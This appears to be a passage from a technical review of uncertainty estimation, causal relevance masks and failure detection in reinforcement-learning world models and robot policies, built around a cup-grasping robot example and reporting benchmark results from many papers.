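The test also fails when the state contains duplicated information. If the state includes both a cup's position and its shadow's position, either one predicts the next position without the other, so both score zero and the test drops both. CDL assumes there are no such duplicates, no hidden variables and no effects within a single time step. In the cup robot's first two rooms, wall colour and cup position duplicate each other in this way, so CBM's reward test would drop both. An ensemble trained on the remaining variables would then agree on the average reward everywhere.

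With enough variety in the data, the test works fairly well. On a simulated set of ten objects that change one another's colours, CDL classified 99.1% to 100% of possible arrows correctly. On a simulated robot arm with 552 possible arrows, it classified 90.2% correctly and got about 54 wrong. An earlier method that penalised the number of arrows reached 84.4% on the arm.

Wang and colleagues also tested CDL under something close to harmless novelty by moving irrelevant markers on the robot's table to places that never occurred in training. They scored each model's predictions of the other variables by log-likelihood, which falls when a model is confidently wrong and so reflects the quality of the predicted probabilities as well as accuracy. CDL did about as well as before, while models that used every variable for every prediction got much worse.

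CBM also changes the dynamics model so that it scores candidate next values instead of predicting the next value directly, which suits abrupt events such as a gripper touching a block. The improvement in the graph was small, but it had a large effect on the mask.

| Task | Measure | Direct prediction | Scoring candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Arrows correct | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Pick up a block | Variables correctly kept or dropped | 53.2% | 95.7% |
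| Stack blocks | Variables correctly kept or dropped | 59.6% | 95.7% |

The difference probably arises because one false arrow into a reward-relevant cause brings in a chain of irrelevant variables. The figures somewhat overstate how well the mask performs, because Wang and colleagues supplied the true causes of reward for this comparison.

They then trained policies with learned reward models and replaced all task-irrelevant variables with random noise. Policies with CBM's mask or a perfect mask kept roughly the same success rate. CDL's policies failed to generalise because its mask included movable objects that the task didn't involve. But CBM needs a ready-made list of variables, and Wang and colleagues leave camera images to future work.

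### Uncertainty inside a causal model

CDL and CBM use their masks for prediction and control. *BECAUSE* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2024) also computes an uncertainty penalty from a causal representation. Its agent learns offline, from existing recordings, so it can't test an action it is unsure about.

BECAUSE represents the probability of the next state s′ as

T(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M μ(s′)

The function φ turns the present state and action into a list of features, and μ does the same for the next state. Each entry of the matrix M links one present feature to one next feature, so a zero means there is no arrow between them. To find M, the method minimises

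average of ‖μ(s′)ᵀK⁻¹ − φ(s, a)ᵀM‖² + λ‖M‖₀

The first term is prediction error, with K a scaling matrix computed from μ. The second counts the nonzero entries of M, which favours a sparse matrix. In practice, Lin and colleagues use statistical independence tests to decide which entries to remove, and alternate between updating M and updating the features. They also average the matrices from different batches of data, with weights intended to correct for hidden confounders. The method assumes that the same arrows hold in training and in use.

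This objective removes false links between features, but it doesn't contain reward, so it gives no reason to drop a feature that the task doesn't need. For example, a wall colour that predicts its own next value can keep its arrow and stay in the representation. BECAUSE therefore computes uncertainty over a causal description of the dynamics, which may include much more than the causes of reward.

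The uncertainty estimate is an *energy score* E(s, a). A neural network learns to give low scores to transitions that fit the learned dynamics and high scores to artificial ones. Lin and colleagues make the artificial transitions by combining features from different recordings, such as the cup position from one and the wall colour from another. A high score is supposed to mean that the recorded policy rarely visited such a situation, so the energy score is closer to a novelty score computed on learned features than to outcome disagreement. If both features remain, training on these combinations could even teach the network to give a high score to a familiar cup position with an unfamiliar wall colour.

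The planner subtracts the score from the reward at each step:

Q̄(s, a) = r(s, a) − E(s, a) + expected value of the next state

This is pessimistic planning with λ = 1 and E in place of u. The penalty is stronger than it looks because rewards lie between 0 and 1 but the network's output lies between −1 and 1, so a familiar step can receive a bonus. A step that earns nothing and has an energy of −0.9 scores 0.9, and a step that reaches the goal and has an energy of 0.9 scores only 0.1. If we ignore later rewards, the planner would choose the familiar step.

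Lin and colleagues also derive an error bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward lost compared with the best policy is at most, up to constant factors,

min{ C₁ log(‖M‖₀/ξ) √|S|, C₂ σ √‖M‖₀ } × Σₕ E[ √( log(1/δ) / n(sₕ, aₕ) ) ]

Here ‖M‖₀ is the number of arrows in the true matrix, |S| is the number of states, σ is the noise in the dynamics, ξ is a chosen accuracy, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The sum runs over the steps of the task, and n(s, a) is how often the recordings contain a state and action that the best policy would visit. Quadrupling the data halves the bound. When the second term in the braces is the smaller one, cutting the number of arrows to a quarter also halves the bound.

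The bound supports the method less than this suggests. The proof first limits the error by the sum of the two terms in the braces, then replaces the sum with the smaller term. A sum of positive terms is never smaller than its larger term, so this step needs a justification that the proof doesn't provide. With the larger term instead, more data still help, but sparsity may help very little. The proof also relies on an uncertainty estimate that reliably exceeds the model's error, and Lin and colleagues don't prove that the trained energy network provides one. Finally, n counts full states, so for a green room that never appears in the recordings, n is zero and the bound is infinite regardless of the matrix.

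### Where the gain comes from

The experiments cover 18 tasks, which combine three simulated environments, three qualities of recorded behaviour (random, medium and expert), and two conditions (familiar and changed). In Lift, a robot arm raises a cube whose colour was correlated with its position during training, and the changed version breaks that correlation. In Unlock, an agent fetches a key and opens doors, and the changed version has more doors. In Crash, a driving simulator, the goal is to cause a collision with a pedestrian, and the changed version has a different number of pedestrians.

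The table gives average success rates. MOPO, the planner that penalises ensemble uncertainty, has no causal structure.

| Method | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| BECAUSE | 73.3% | 43.0% |
| BECAUSE without pessimistic planning | 64.4% | 32.4% |
| BECAUSE with every arrow present | 57.9% | 33.2% |
| BECAUSE without repeated updates of the matrix | 39.3% | 25.2% |
| MOPO | 53.4% | 28.1% |

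MOPO had the best averages among the ten competing methods. De Haan and colleagues' mask search, adapted to work without trial runs, scored only 25.8% and 19.9%.

Part of the gain comes from the uncertainty penalty. Without pessimistic planning, BECAUSE loses 8.9 percentage points in familiar conditions and 10.6 in changed ones, though it still beats MOPO. Without the sparse matrix, it loses 15.4 and 9.8 points, respectively. The causal world model therefore matters at least as much as the penalty in familiar conditions and about as much in changed ones.

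Pessimism helped most in Lift with expert recordings. When the link between colour and position changed, the success rate was 93.7% with pessimistic planning and 58.3% without it. Pessimism also raised the success rate from 68.6% to 92.8% when the link stayed the same, so the improvement may not come entirely from solving the wall-colour problem. In the changed version of Unlock with random recordings, the difference between planning with and without pessimism was just over one percentage point.

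None of these comparisons shows that computing uncertainty inside the causal representation helps. Removing the sparse matrix changes both the world model and the features used to compute the energy score, and the version without pessimism also changes the planner's sampling rule. A controlled test would keep the causal world model fixed and compare two penalties, one computed from its features and one from the raw state. It would also count how often each penalty stops the agent because of a harmless change, since a higher success rate could also come from avoiding real errors.

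### Filtering distractors in 2026

Newer world models try to filter out irrelevant information from images, using different criteria for relevance. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) uses controllability. Its model predicts features of the next image instead of its pixels and divides each image's 192 features into 128 controllable and 64 uncontrollable ones. One network is trained to recover the agent's action from the controllable features of successive images. Another tries to recover it from the uncontrollable features, and the model is trained to make it fail. The planner then uses only the controllable features.

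They compared it with LeWM, which has neither the split nor the action-recovery network, and with SMWM, which recovers actions from all the features together. The distractors were two coloured rectangles that moved along the edges of the image without covering the task. All the models in the second half of the table had distractors in their training images.

| Task | LeWM, clean | SMWM, clean | CF-JEPA, clean | LeWM, distractors | SMWM, distractors | CF-JEPA, distractors |
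|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| PushT | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Cube | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| TwoRoom | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With two distractors, the split gave a clear advantage over SMWM only on Reacher, where a thin arm takes up little of the image. It helped more in crowded scenes. With 64 rectangles on PushT, CF-JEPA succeeded in 57% of trials and SMWM in 27%. But on clean scenes, CF-JEPA trailed LeWM by 25 points on Reacher and 18 on PushT. Byrd and colleagues suspect that clean PushT images contain nothing uncontrollable, so training pushed useful information into the part that the planner ignores.

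This rule is narrower than CDL's. It assumes that the uncontrollable part of a scene never affects the controllable part, so it doesn't properly account for a conveyor belt or, in Byrd and colleagues' own example, a person working next to the robot.

Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, filter the image before it reaches the encoder. An attention map dims some patches, a penalty limits how much the map keeps, and a network that must recover the agent's action prevents the map from dimming everything. They report that this matches DreamerV3 on standard control tasks and consistently beats it on tasks with visual distractions. The map depends on the model's previous internal state and not on the current image, so a hazard that suddenly appears in a dimmed patch may reach the encoder only faintly.

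*World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a written description of the task to determine what the model keeps. Its encoder is trained on pairs of images, one with distractors and one without, and has to predict the features of the clean image from the cluttered one and the description. The distractors look and move like the real target, so controllability or motion alone would not easily single out the target. With eight distractors, the model kept 83.8% of the success rate it had on clean scenes, averaged over three environments, while the competing models kept 42.0%. Training the competing models on equally cluttered scenes did not reliably help. The method can keep an uncontrollable warning light if the task description and the clean images include it, but someone has to decide what a clean image contains.

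These results are about control. Byrd and colleagues report no measure of uncertainty, and neither of the other two papers presents its filter as a way to improve uncertainty estimates. Better control isn't evidence of better uncertainty estimates, as the failed models in Byrd and colleagues' experiments illustrate. With distractors on Reacher, SMWM's features collapsed until they varied along essentially one direction, and the arm could no longer be recovered from them. The members of an ensemble given those features might agree almost perfectly, because nearly every image would produce the same input, even though the robot failed in nine trials out of ten.

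## The view that uncertainty should be measured in the decision itself

Some researchers would keep the features unchanged and measure the agent's uncertainty about cost, value or action. A feature that affects none of these then adds nothing to the uncertainty, and the approach doesn't require a causal graph.

### What an answer would be worth

The idea goes back to the 1966 paper by Howard that supplied the whale-steak example. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, apply it to agents that learn a model of their surroundings. If a piece of knowledge would not change what the agent does, it would not change the agent's future rewards either, so it is worth nothing. In general,

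value of information = E[max Q] − max E[Q]

Here Q is the total reward from taking an action and acting well afterwards, E is the average over the models the agent considers possible, and max gives the value of the best action. The first term is the average reward if the agent could learn the true values before choosing, and the second is the average reward if it has to choose now.

Suppose the cup robot can grasp or stand still, and two models are equally probable.

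| What is in doubt | Model 1: grasp / stand still | Model 2: grasp / stand still | Standard deviation for the grasp | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much the cup is worth | 1.8 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Whether the whole room pays well | 10.9 / 10 | −9.1 / −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Whether the grasp does harm | 0.5 / 0 | −0.5 / 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the first two rows, grasping is better under both models, so the robot should grasp regardless of which model is true. A monitor that stopped the robot whenever the standard deviation exceeded 0.7 would stop it in those two cases and let it go ahead in the third, the only case where learning which model is true could change its choice.

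The middle row also shows a weakness in the version that Dearden and colleagues use. Their formula takes one action at a time and compares its possible values with the expected values of the others. It gives 4.55 for the grasp in the middle row because it compares a possible grasp value of −9.1 with the average value of standing still, which is 0. But the two values rise and fall together, so the robot would never switch.

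The two-feature model from the beginning gives a more realistic test. If standing still earns 0, the value of information for a near cup in a blue room is 0.56 after the 100 cases where cup and wall always matched, so it would be worth asking someone. After the 100 cases where they varied independently, a near cup beside a green wall has five times the variance of one beside a blue wall, but the value of information is only about 0.00007.

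Computing the quantity is harder in larger problems. Dearden and colleagues keep a probability distribution over possible environments, draw a sample of them, solve each one and compare the resulting values. This suits problems with few states, but robots that work from camera images need approximations.

*Value equivalence* applies similar reasoning to the world model. Two models are value equivalent if

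r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

is the same in both for every action and every value function v in a chosen set. Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and the sum is the expected value of the next state. This is looser than bisimulation, which also requires the probabilities of reaching each group of states to match.

Suppose the robot's arm reaches 50 cm and a belt leaves each cup at either 20 or 40 cm. A model that always predicts 30 cm gets every position wrong but still predicts the right value, since every cup is within reach. Likewise, two ensemble members that predict 20 cm and 40 cm agree about the value even though they disagree about the position. However, the equivalence holds only for the chosen set. If the arm reached only 35 cm, half of the cups would be out of reach, but the model that predicts 30 cm would still predict that every grasp succeeds.

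### Testing whether cost has risen

An agent can also use the results of its actions instead of predictions. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) train a policy together with an upper limit on its expected cost, which holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99%, in conditions like those of training. If the robot's costs in a new place exceed the limit by more than chance would explain, the method flags a change for the worse.

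Let costs lie between 0 and 1, let C be the limit, and let c be the average cost over n trials in the new place. If c is above C, the probability of an average at least this high, had the expected cost not risen, is at most

exp(−2n(c − C)²)

Farid and colleagues trained a simulated arm on 500 mugs, with a cost of 1 for each failed grasp and a limit of 0.1. Three failures in a row would give exp(−2 × 3 × 0.9²), or about 0.008. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the tests detected the change after four bowls in simulation and three with a real arm. The tests can also indicate that the cost has not risen, or return "unknown" if there is too little evidence either way.

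The comparison closest to the wall-colour problem used a simulated drone that had to avoid obstacles. In one setting the obstacle layout was new, but the expected cost stayed within 0.02 of its training value. Two common detectors based on the confidence of the policy's output flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the cost tests flagged 0.1%. That low rate is partly a matter of definition, because the cost tests check for higher cost and the cost had barely changed. They were also slow to detect a moderate danger. Ten flights of a real drone through narrower gaps did not provide enough evidence to raise an alarm.

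On the other hand, both tests raised an alarm when Farid and colleagues blew air at the real drone with a fan at its strongest setting, about 5 metres per second. The policy's depth images contained no trace of the wind, so no mask over them could have helped.

The test can count costs only after the robot has incurred them. That is acceptable for dropped mugs but much less so for collisions. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead, but the agent then again needs a model whose errors it can recognise.

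### Weighing a shift by its effect on the prediction

A trained predictor already contains some information about which inputs matter to it, because its output changes with some of them and hardly at all with others. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, use this to give each input a score:

score(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

Here f is the predictor and p is the density of the training inputs. The gradient ∇f points in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, and ∇log p points towards more common inputs. The term Δf, the sum of the second derivatives, makes the score average zero on the training data. If new data come from a density q, the average becomes

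−E[ ∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x)/p(x)) ]

A shift therefore counts only to the extent that it lies along a direction the predictor responds to. Even a large shift perpendicular to that direction leaves the average at zero.

In one example, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct answer is x₂ − x₁. For a perfect predictor, the score is x₁ − x₂. Moving all the data 10 units in the direction (1, 1) leaves the average score at 0, while moving it 10 units in the direction (1, −1) raises the average to 14.1. A novelty score based on density would change equally in both cases. Kozyra and Reinert ran this experiment with a small trained network and found that the size of the score and the network's error peaked in the same directions.

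But the perfect predictor scores 14.1 in one direction, even though it makes no errors in either. The method measures how far a shift moves the prediction, not whether the prediction is wrong. A robot that has learned to judge cup positions perfectly would trigger it if someone moved all the cups.

Results on images are mixed. When Kozyra and Reinert moved handwritten digits around a blank frame, neither the classifier's accuracy nor the score changed. When they rotated the digits, accuracy fell and the score rose. On larger collections, they measured the probability that a shifted image scores higher than an ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the method reached 0.63 and the best competitor 0.61. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the simple version reached 0.72, below the best competitor's 0.76, but a version that combines the responses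 of many categories reached 0.80.

These benchmarks count every shifted image as one to detect, even when the classifier gets it right, so they can't measure how well a method ignores harmless changes. The digits are better evidence for that. The method also needs a separate model to estimate ∇log p, and Kozyra and Reinert acknowledge having no simple practical test of whether that model is accurate enough. Their guarantees concern averages over many inputs, but a robot has to decide about the scene in front of it.

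### Disagreement about actions

Many robot policies learn by imitation and never predict a cost or a value, so their uncertainty has to be measured in the action. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) does this for policies that use *flow matching*. Like diffusion policies, these policies refine random numbers into actions step by step. At each step, a network outputs a velocity, which is the direction and speed of the change.

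Comparing the finished actions of two models would mix ignorance with randomness. If the robot may pass an obstacle on either side, two identical models can pick different sides by chance. Römer and colleagues instead give both models the same half-finished action and compare their velocities, so identical models always score zero. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of actions is

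∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds

where u₁ and u₂ are the two velocities and s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for finished actions. A difference at s = 0.9 counts 36 times as much as one at s = 0.2. They call the resulting measure *velocity-field disagreement*.

Römer and colleagues tested the new measure by comparing the disagreement at the start of ten simulated household tasks with how often the policy then succeeded. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that more disagreement always went with less success. For one policy, the correlation was 0.71 for the new measure and 0.50 for the distance between finished actions. For another policy, the correlations were 0.44 and −0.12.

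They then used the measure as an alarm during 1,800 simulated runs in which they changed the camera angle, lighting, background, layout, sensor noise or the robot's starting position. They set each alarm threshold using successful runs in unchanged scenes. In a second test, a real robot arm did three tasks with unfamiliar objects in the background, such as fruit or a pan, and succeeded in 85 of 152 runs. The table compares the measure with the spread of a single policy's actions and with two novelty scores. One, logpZO, estimates how improbable the observation is. The other, RND-OE, applies random network distillation to the policy's internal features.

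| Alarm | Camera moved: failures caught | Camera moved: successful runs cleared | Real arm: failures caught | Real arm: successful runs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 99% | 32% | 90% | 49% |
| RND-OE | 100% | 22% | 98% | 40% |
| Spread of one policy's actions | 73% | 74% | 22% | 85% |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 90% | 54% | 60% | 87% |

Under camera changes, the two novelty scores caught almost every failure, but they also raised false alarms in 68% and 78% of successful runs. Changed backgrounds are more like the green wall. In those tests, each novelty score raised false alarms in 67% of successful runs, while velocity-field disagreement did so in 40% and still caught 94% of the failures.

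Velocity-field disagreement was not the best measure in every setting. Under camera changes, the spread of a single policy's actions did slightly better overall. Velocity-field disagreement missed 40% of the failures on the real arm and 70% in a task with a drawer. Its correct alarms on the real arm came about halfway through the time allowed on average, compared with about 15% of the way through for the novelty scores. In a task where nothing had changed since training, it caught only 38% of the failures, so models can agree on an action that doesn't work.

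Running the second model lengthened each decision by about half, from 170 to 259 milliseconds. Using four models instead of two raised the average of the two rates on the real arm (failures caught and successes cleared) from 73% to 78%, but each decision took about two and a half times as long as with one policy.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reported better results for novelty detection in an earlier study, *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* The alarm they introduced, logpZO, was the most consistent of the nine they tested and ranked in the top three for accuracy in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons. They did not test ensembles, because ensembles require more computing and because random network distillation had done better in earlier work. On real robots with unfamiliar starting conditions, most of their alarms flagged many successful runs as failures, and sometimes nearly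 all of them. Setting the threshold using successful runs from the new conditions helped, but this requires collecting those runs first.

Xu and colleagues partly defend these alarms. Many of the flagged runs were slow or jerky even though the robot finished the task, so perhaps they should count as failures. A designer who cares about smooth movement might agree, but the alarms are still false for someone who only wants the cup picked up.

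The newest method needs no second model. In *EqC*, a policy starts with a random action and adjusts it to increase its energy, a learned score of how well the action suits the situation. Training on demonstrations determines how much the energy should rise during these adjustments. If the actual rise departs from this for several decisions in a row, the robot asks for help. On pooled simulated runs, this caught 77.9% of failures, with false alarms in 8.5% of successes. An older signal, based on how poorly the generated action fits the policy's training objective, caught 61.3% of failures, with false alarms in 10.2% of successes. These results are only indirectly comparable with those of Römer and colleagues, because the threshold in EqC was chosen with the help of failed runs and the pool included unchanged scenes.

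The requests for help were also well timed. A real two-armed robot learning to stack blocks started with a success rate of zero. After 30 demonstrations of how to recover, each recorded when the signal triggered a request for help, it succeeded in 96.7% of tests. The same controller reached 58.3% when a skilled person decided when to step in.

### When every model has learned the same mistake

Any alarm based on a model can be misled by what the model has wrongly learned. If a policy has learned to rely on wall colour, its actions are sensitive to wall colour, and so is any uncertainty computed from those actions. The agent may then stop at a harmless green wall, as it would with a novelty score. It may also fail to stop when it should if every model has learned the same mistake, which can happen with fragmented data.

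The linear cup model shows how that agreement can come about. Suppose each member of an ensemble learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If cup and wall are equal in every training case, each adjustment changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Members that start from different random weights therefore still make different predictions about a near cup in a blue room, while members that start from the same weights all make the same prediction. If the starting weights are 0.1 for the cup and 0.5 for the wall, every member ends near 0.3 and 0.7, even if the data are shuffled, and predicts −0.4 when the true reward is 1.

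Römer and colleagues build their large ensembles in a similar way, by training copies of one base policy on the same data in different orders. Large networks are not linear, and the copies did disagree, including in most of the failures under changed backgrounds. But the experiments did not distinguish failures in which both copies relied on the same spurious correlate from other failures.

A defender of the decision-based view can reply that the first kind of alarm is often justified. In one test by Xu and colleagues, a robot that had learned to clean up spills with white and grey towels usually failed when given a green one. Its policy depended on the towel's colour, even though colour does not affect how well a towel absorbs a spill. A relevance mask that left out colour would have suppressed a correct warning while the policy went on using colour. On this view, the agent's uncertainty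 should reflect whatever the policy uses, and the remedy for a needless dependence is to retrain the policy on more varied data.

This reply does not help when the models agree on the wrong action. One remedy is to make the models use different features, as in the mask search of de Haan and colleagues. But that again requires a list of separate features, which the decision-based view was meant to avoid.

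The other remedy is the cost test, which works because a failed grasp incurs the same cost however confident the models were. The test is too slow to prevent the first failure, so a robot could combine it with disagreement between models. The robot would use disagreement to decide whether to attempt each grasp, and the record of recent costs to detect errors that all the models share. The record can reveal these errors only if the robot keeps acting. If the shared error makes every model predict −0.4 for a good grasp, the robot stands still and incurs no cost from failed grasps, so the test cannot detect the error.

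## Whether an agent's own data can reveal the causes

Most of the methods so far rely on someone to vary the conditions, list the features or indicate which ones matter. It would be more convenient if an agent could work out the causes of reward from its own record of observations, actions and rewards. There are good arguments that it can, but some experiments have been discouraging.

### Acting as a form of experiment

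An agent that learns *online*, by acting and observing the results, is already intervening. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that such an agent gains causal knowledge without any special method. Reward comes after the action, so it can't have caused the action. That leaves only a confounder of action and reward as a source of misleading correlation. But the agent chose its actions on the basis of its own observations, so it has access to everything that influenced them. If X includes all the direct causes of the action A, then for any later outcome Y

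P(Y | X, do(A)) = P(Y | X, A)

Their example comes from sports such as hockey. A player is healthy half of the time and close to the goal half of the time, and the goalkeeper is healthy half of the time, all independently. The player shoots only when healthy and close. A shot scores only if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is unhealthy. A coach who can't observe the player's health sees half of the shots from close range go in. But if the coach orders a shot from close range, the chance of scoring is only a quarter, because the player is unhealthy half of the time. Healthy players know that they are healthy, so they know their chance of scoring from close range is one half, whether they choose to shoot or someone makes them.

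This argument covers the agent's actions, but not the features of the scene. In the cup robot's two rooms, it shows that grasping a near cup beside a white wall causes reward and that grasping a far cup beside a blue wall does not. It doesn't show whether the cup's distance or the wall's colour makes the difference. If the robot can drag a cup to the front of the high shelf, it can create the missing case, a near cup in a blue room. If it can only grasp or stand still, it has to wait for someone else to create that case.

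A relevance mask can also void the guarantee. Suppose the robot has always grasped only when a warning light was off, and a designer then removes the light from its records. X no longer includes all the causes of the grasp, so the robot is in the same position as the coach. Its records show that grasping near cups earns high reward, but not that this holds only while the light is off. The features that guided past behaviour therefore need to stay in the data until the agent has worked out which features affect its reward.

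### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, ask what an agent must know if it still performs well after its environment changes. The agent makes one decision, and its reward depends on that decision and on the environment. The changes are *local interventions*, or random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value or moving an object by 10 cm. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't practise in the new conditions. Its *regret* is the expected reward it loses compared with the best policy.

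They prove that, for almost all such tasks, the best policies under all these changes determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects reward. If the agent's regret δ is small, its policies determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, a good approximate causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret.

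The proof reads the model off the agent's choices. Suppose the cup robot can't see the cup. Grasping earns 1 if the cup is near and −1 if it is far, and standing still earns 0. An observer wants to find p, the probability that the cup is near after someone paints the wall white. The observer tells the robot that someone has painted the wall white with probability q, and has otherwise put the cup out of reach. The expected reward for grasping is then

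q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1

The robot's best choice changes from standing still to grasping when q reaches 1/(2p), so if it switches at 0.625, p must be 0.8. The observer then repeats the procedure with blue paint. Another switch at 0.625 would mean that paint has no effect on where the cup is, whereas a switch at 0.83 would mean that p is 0.6 with blue paint. Richens and Everitt show that enough of these tests recover the whole graph, including variables the agent never observes. They also tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, and the recovered graphs became less accurate as the agent's regret grew.

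Ordinary training may not produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model, and so can't generalise, if its training data don't determine the model. The theorem therefore supports the pessimists in the cup robot's case, because no training method that uses only the records of the two rooms can guarantee low regret after someone repaints one of them.

Richens and Everitt's proof also requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, although they expect that robustness to fewer changes would still reveal part of the graph. The proof excludes tasks in which the agent's action affects its reward by changing the environment, which rules out most of robotics. They expect the result to extend to those tasks, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper titled *Agents Robust to Distribution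 Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. A related theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025) concerns agents that can pursue many goals in one environment, but an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead need not learn how the environment changes.

Even a robust agent would not already have a mask that a designer could use. In Richens and Everitt's diagrams, everything the agent observes affects its decision, and the decision affects reward. Wall colour therefore counts as a variable that affects reward, and a robust robot that sees the wall must have learned how wall colour relates to the other variables. A designer could use the resulting graph to exclude wall colour because it affects reward only through the robot's decision. But the same rule would exclude the cup's shadow, which is useful when the cup is out of view.

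### Agents that design their own experiments

*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) describes an agent that chooses curiosity-driven interventions and uses the results to refine several causal graphs, each of which applies under different hidden conditions. The agent generalised to new contexts in synthetic tasks and a robot-arm task. Several tests in 2026 instead gave language models a budget for experiments and asked them to find the causes.

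Of these, *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the search for a relevance mask. It tested 13 models in 3,802 runs. The model gets variables with meaningless names and has to find the direct causes of an outcome. It can use its budget for observations or for experiments, which use more of it and set chosen variables to different values in two groups. A simple statistical procedure, which tests each variable while holding the others fixed, found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials on the standard budget. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 15 problems of a fixed set, so a current AI system can find causes by experiment when the variables are clearly defined.

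Weaker models mostly failed to collect the right evidence. Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of the errors to how the models designed experiments rather than how they interpreted results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right causes in 14 of 15 problems when given data from properly controlled experiments, but in nine when the experiments let other variables change as well. Raising its budget 125-fold increased its success rate from 17% to 78%, but it still rarely held the other variables fixed. A written five-step procedure got three other models to run controlled experiments, although they remained less accurate than GPT-6 Astra.

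Some of these errors would do no harm in a relevance mask. An experiment that lets the other variables respond measures a variable's total effect, including indirect effects. The benchmark counts indirect causes as wrong answers, but a mask has to keep them, such as the speed of the conveyor belt. Failing to test a variable at all is more serious, and accounted for 69% of the errors in problems without indirect effects and 42% in problems with them.

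An agent can predict well without having found the causes. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict a property of a new crystal and to state the causal graph behind it. With recorded data alone, GPT-5.2 predicted correctly in 92% of problems with six variables, but its graphs scored 0.47, where 1 means every arrow is right. When it could also run experiments, its accuracy fell to 80% but its graph score rose to 0.80. Models often stopped too early, leaving about half of their experiments unused. Adding a step in which the model checked its hypothesis against the data raised accuracy on smaller problems from 48% to 60%.

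In a third benchmark, a classical method still beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) combined the PC algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions and scored 42.7%, while the two models scored 31.7% and 22.9% respectively. Random graphs scored 23.6%, so the weaker results were indistinguishable from guessing, and Deb and colleagues present their figures mainly as a check of the test itself. The paper also predates GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on another benchmark.

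### A small world where the right mask is known

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, created a world in which they knew which features matter, then tried to identify those features from data. On an 8 × 8 grid, an agent has 60 steps to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six of them matter: the agent's position (two numbers), the key's position (two numbers), whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The other six are a colour that stays fixed during an episode, a bit that flips at every step, the position of a wandering object (two numbers) and the position of an object that jumps at random (two numbers).

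The grid is small enough to compute the exact value of every state. Wang and colleagues could therefore measure how much the value changes, on average, when only one feature changes. They scaled these figures to add up to 1. The agent's horizontal position received the largest weight, 0.29, and the six irrelevant features received 0. They then defined

decision-relevant prediction error = average of Σⱼ wⱼ (predicted valueⱼ − true valueⱼ)²

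where wⱼ is the weight of feature j and the average covers ten predicted steps from many starting states. Total error is the same quantity with equal weights for all twelve features.

They compared 55 world models, all with the same kind of planner. They built 48 of them by taking the true rules of the grid and adding chosen amounts of noise to the relevant and irrelevant features. The other seven were trained neural networks. Across all 55, success had a rank correlation of −0.84 with decision-relevant error, but only −0.25 with total error. For the 48 models with added noise, the correlations were −0.98 and −0.32. Two of these models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, but the one with noise only in the irrelevant features succeeded in 97% of episodes and the other in 37%. Planning further ahead made relevant errors more harmful, while irrelevant errors were harmless at every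 depth.

Part of this result follows from the design, because the planner evaluates predicted states using only the six relevant features. The seven trained networks also don't support it. Among them, both kinds of error had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so neither ranked the models reliably. The experiment is better evidence of how useful a correct mask would be. A list of the relevant features worked as well as the exact weights. The error in the predicted state's value also reached −0.98 without such a list, but it requires the exact value of every state.

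Wang and colleagues tried to obtain the list from data but failed. They used exploratory data to train a network that estimates the value of a state, then replaced one feature at a time with another sampled value and recorded how much the estimate changed. The resulting weights gave the six irrelevant features 39% to 42% of the total, compared with 50% under equal weighting. Among the relevant features, the estimated weights had a correlation of only 0.09 with the true ones. Prediction error computed with the estimated weights had a correlation of −0.24 with success, no better than total error.

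They think this happened because rewards are rare and because replacing one feature creates states unlike any in the data. Like *ActGaze*, the method measured only what a network relied on. The method is only one estimator, and an agent that tested features by acting might do better.

They also tested how sensitive the measure is to mistakes in the mask, using the 48 controlled models.

| Features counted | Correlation with success |
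|---|---|
| The six relevant ones | −0.98 |
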